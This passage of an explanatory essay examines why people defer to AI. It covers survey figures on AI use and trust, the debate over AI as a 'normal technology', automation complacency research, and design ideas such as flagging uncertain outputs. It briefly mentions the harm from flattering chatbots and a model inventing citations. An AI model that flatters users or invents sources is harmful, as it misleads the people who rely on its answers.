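| Americans who say they interact with AI several times a day or more | 27% (August 2024) | 36% (February 2026) |
| Americans with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |
| Americans with little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
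| People in six countries who used generative AI in the past week | 18% (2024) | 34% (2025) |
| People worldwide who used a chatbot for news in the past week | 7% (2025) | 10% (2026) |

Pew also found that chatbot use rose from 33% of American adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026. That comparison is rougher, because the survey question changed from whether people had ever used a chatbot to whether they ever do. But use of chatbots for news did not rise in Britain or the United States, according to Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* (2026).

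Americans have not become more confident in AI companies as they have become more familiar with AI. Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, yet they are more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. A survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne found that people in 17 countries used AI more in the 2025 edition than in 2022, but trusted it less and worried about it more.

People who distrust a company don't necessarily doubt a particular answer from its AI. In the 2025 Reuters Institute survey, half of the people who had seen AI answers in search results said they trusted them. In 2026, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. Neither survey followed the same people over time, so neither can separate these explanations.

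Checking is harder to measure. A little under half of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that almost nobody does, but its 4% figure is a share of everyone surveyed in 27 countries, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Among those who click through, 44% say they want to verify facts. For AI answers in search results, a third of people said they always or often follow the links, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

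These are self-reports, and they may overstate how much people check. When Kim and colleagues recorded what people did, most never opened a source. In the KPMG survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. None of these figures measures whether the same users check less as they gain experience, so they can't test for verification drift.

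Together, the surveys suggest that deferring to AI can become normal even while people still say they distrust it, just as a driver may regularly complain about a navigation app and still follow it every day.

### Whether AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that AI will follow the path of earlier technologies. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but slow. In their account, researchers first develop a capability, then companies build products with it, people learn to use those products, and organisations and laws adapt. Faster research does little to speed up the later stages.

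Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI's benefits and risks arise when people put it to use, which gives institutions many chances to shape the outcome. The word doesn't imply that AI is harmless or predictable, and they acknowledge that the harm from flattering chatbots took most observers by surprise.

Their evidence includes about 50 kinds of software that predict how people will behave, such as tools for assessing criminal or insurance risk. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods. In their view, safety is part of the reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice.

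The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that a computer cost far more than access to a chatbot. The Reuters Institute estimates that weekly use of generative AI grew about three times as fast as internet use did around 2000.

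A comparison with calculators is even less exact, because there are no sound yearly figures on how often people used them. Owning a calculator also didn't necessarily mean relying on it, just as trying ChatGPT once doesn't mean relying on it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious institutions, set the pace of AI adoption. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a treatment plan immediately. The reply attributes this to AI's breadth, since people in almost any job can consult a general system that answers in ordinary language, much as a lawyer might consult a paralegal. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption among legal professionals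 rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure: about 12% of doctors in 2024 used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Part of the gap may come from differences in the questions, since "clinical decisions" can cover far more than a diagnosis. Neither figure measures how often doctors accepted an answer without checking it.

The critics are probably right about how individuals come to defer to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about institutions. Polyp detectors went through dozens of randomized trials, and European courts spent years deciding what a credit agency must explain. But lawyers began filing invented citations within months of ChatGPT's release, without waiting for their firms or the courts to adopt anything. A person can start deferring to a chatbot immediately and on their own, while the tests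 and rules that would make this safer depend on slow institutions.

AI also improves faster than earlier tools did. A person who learned a calculator's limits in 1980 could rely on that knowledge for decades, but experience of a language model may be out of date within months. The critics expect progress to speed up sharply within two to ten years, once AI can improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a speed-up would remove the barriers outside the laboratory, but they accept that it would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

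Other critics object to the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that gradual effects don't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a change that begins slowly can still produce something new. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, refers to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. If that is a fair reading, the name obscures a large change, since no earlier tool in this history decided what a whole company should do. Deference on that scale would be new even if it developed slowly.

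The thesis has become more specific since 2025. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the thesis's claim about jobs depends on slow adoption, but its claim about misuse doesn't, because attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adapt. They also acknowledged mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help. Deference is similar to misuse in that a person can trust a wrong answer without waiting for organisations to adapt.

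### Whether fewer errors will make deference safe

Another argument for eventual deference, which doesn't depend on history, is that AI makes fewer mistakes each year, so relying on it will eventually be as safe as relying on a calculator.

Deference to AI would follow the earlier path if error rates fell far enough. Cutting a 2% error rate to one error in a million uses, a 20,000-fold reduction, would take about 14 years even if the rate halved every year. Much deference would be sensible long before then, because an error rate of one in a thousand is good enough for most low-stakes questions. But error rates do not always fall steadily. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 invented a larger share of its citations than the best GPT-4o release had a year earlier. People also hand over harder work as models improve, so the error rate they see in practice may fall more slowly than the rate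 on a fixed test.

People may also become worse at catching mistakes as mistakes become rarer. In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They found that both experts and beginners showed complacency, in which people monitor a system too little, and automation bias, in which they adopt its advice without checking independently. They linked both habits to the way people divide their attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that people skip checks most often when they have a lot of other work to do.

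*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that these habits lead to two kinds of mistake. A doctor makes an error of commission by removing harmless tissue because a detector marked it, and an error of omission by overlooking a polyp because the detector didn't mark it. Warnings and source links mostly help with errors of commission, since nothing on the screen prompts doubt about what the system left out.

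People searching images can miss far more targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find target objects in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. Some of these misses were hasty key presses, and in later experiments with simpler images, people missed far fewer rare targets if they could correct their last answer. Reading a legal brief is also different from scanning a picture, so these percentages can't be applied directly to AI. But people who check hundreds of correct outputs in a row could easily fall into the same habit of answering that nothing is wrong.

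An invented example shows whether this would cancel out the gains from better models:

| | Outputs that are wrong | Errors the user misses | Wrong outputs that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's system | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| Improved system | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% |

Users of the improved system are much less vigilant, but fewer mistakes get past them. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only 0.5% of outputs would be wrong. Complacency can't offset a tenfold improvement here, because the share of errors that users miss can rise only from 30% to 100%, slightly more than threefold.

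Total harm also depends on how many outputs people use and how much harm each mistake does. In this example, it rises only if the number of outputs multiplied by the average harm per mistake grows more than 3.75-fold (1.5 ÷ 0.4). Suppose a company goes from 1,000 AI-drafted letters a month to 3,000. It will send 12 faulty letters a month instead of 15. But if the average mistake also does twice as much harm as before, the product grows sixfold and expected total harm is 60% higher.

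Growth of that size is quite possible, since weekly use nearly doubled in a year in the six countries the Reuters Institute surveyed. Even if total harm rose, people might not be worse off overall, because the extra letters would presumably be useful too. Complacency is therefore a weak objection to better models, but it is a good reason not to judge their safety by the error rate alone.

The users in the example would also have little reason to check. If a mistake costs 1,000 pounds, checking an output is worth 35 pounds with the first system (0.05 × 0.7 × 1,000) and 1 pound with the improved one (0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000). Telling people to be more careful is unlikely to change this.

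### Keeping checks useful when errors are rare

A better approach is to direct attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that prompts the user for help when an instruction is ambiguous. A language model suggests several actions and scores how likely each is to be correct. Developers choose a minimum score by testing the planner on instructions whose correct actions they know. If only one action reaches that score, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it prompts the user to choose. Under certain statistical assumptions, the actions that reach the minimum score will include the right one as often as the user has specified.

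Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and flags 1,000 as doubtful. If 40 of the errors are among the flagged outputs, a person who checks only those has a tenth as many items to review and will encounter an error about once in every 25 instead of once in every 200. The other 10 errors get through, and the method depends on the system flagging the outputs most likely to be wrong, which models still do imperfectly.

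Employers can also make people think before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide for themselves first. It also cites evidence that explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. This may be why explanations did so little good in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Airports insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert. A company could similarly plant known errors in AI drafts, provided it reliably removed them afterwards.

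### Narrower systems without conversation

Some designers would avoid part of the problem by building systems that do one job and don't converse. *Lighthouse* (2026), a paper on a digital assistant for exploring civil rights archives, cites cognitive scientists who argue that a conversational interface contributes to misplaced trust in chatbots, because users start to think of them as people. According to the paper, assistants built on generative models also give institutions less direct control and fewer guarantees than assistants that follow fixed rules.

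A narrow system such as a polyp detector is easier to test, and its maker can publish the error rate and retest it after each update. A form that returns a case name and a link also has less opportunity to flatter its user than a chatbot that discusses the case.

However, people also defer to tools that don't converse. They deferred to Horizon, which had no conversational interface, and students accepted wrong answers from a calculator that showed them only numbers. Chen and colleagues' videos also made no clear difference overall to how often people agreed with an AI system, although the videos changed only the system's description, which is a weaker test than changing the system itself.

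Narrow tools also lack some of a chatbot's useful abilities, such as noticing that a nurse has set up a dosage problem incorrectly. Many people would probably keep a general chatbot open beside the specialised tool, because they already have one and it answers questions on any subject.

The proposal makes most sense for tasks that are common and well defined, and where mistakes can do serious harm. A hospital could use a fixed calculator to work out the dose and a language model to check how the nurse set up the problem. It could then test the calculation exhaustively, and a mistake in the conversation with the model could not change the arithmetic.
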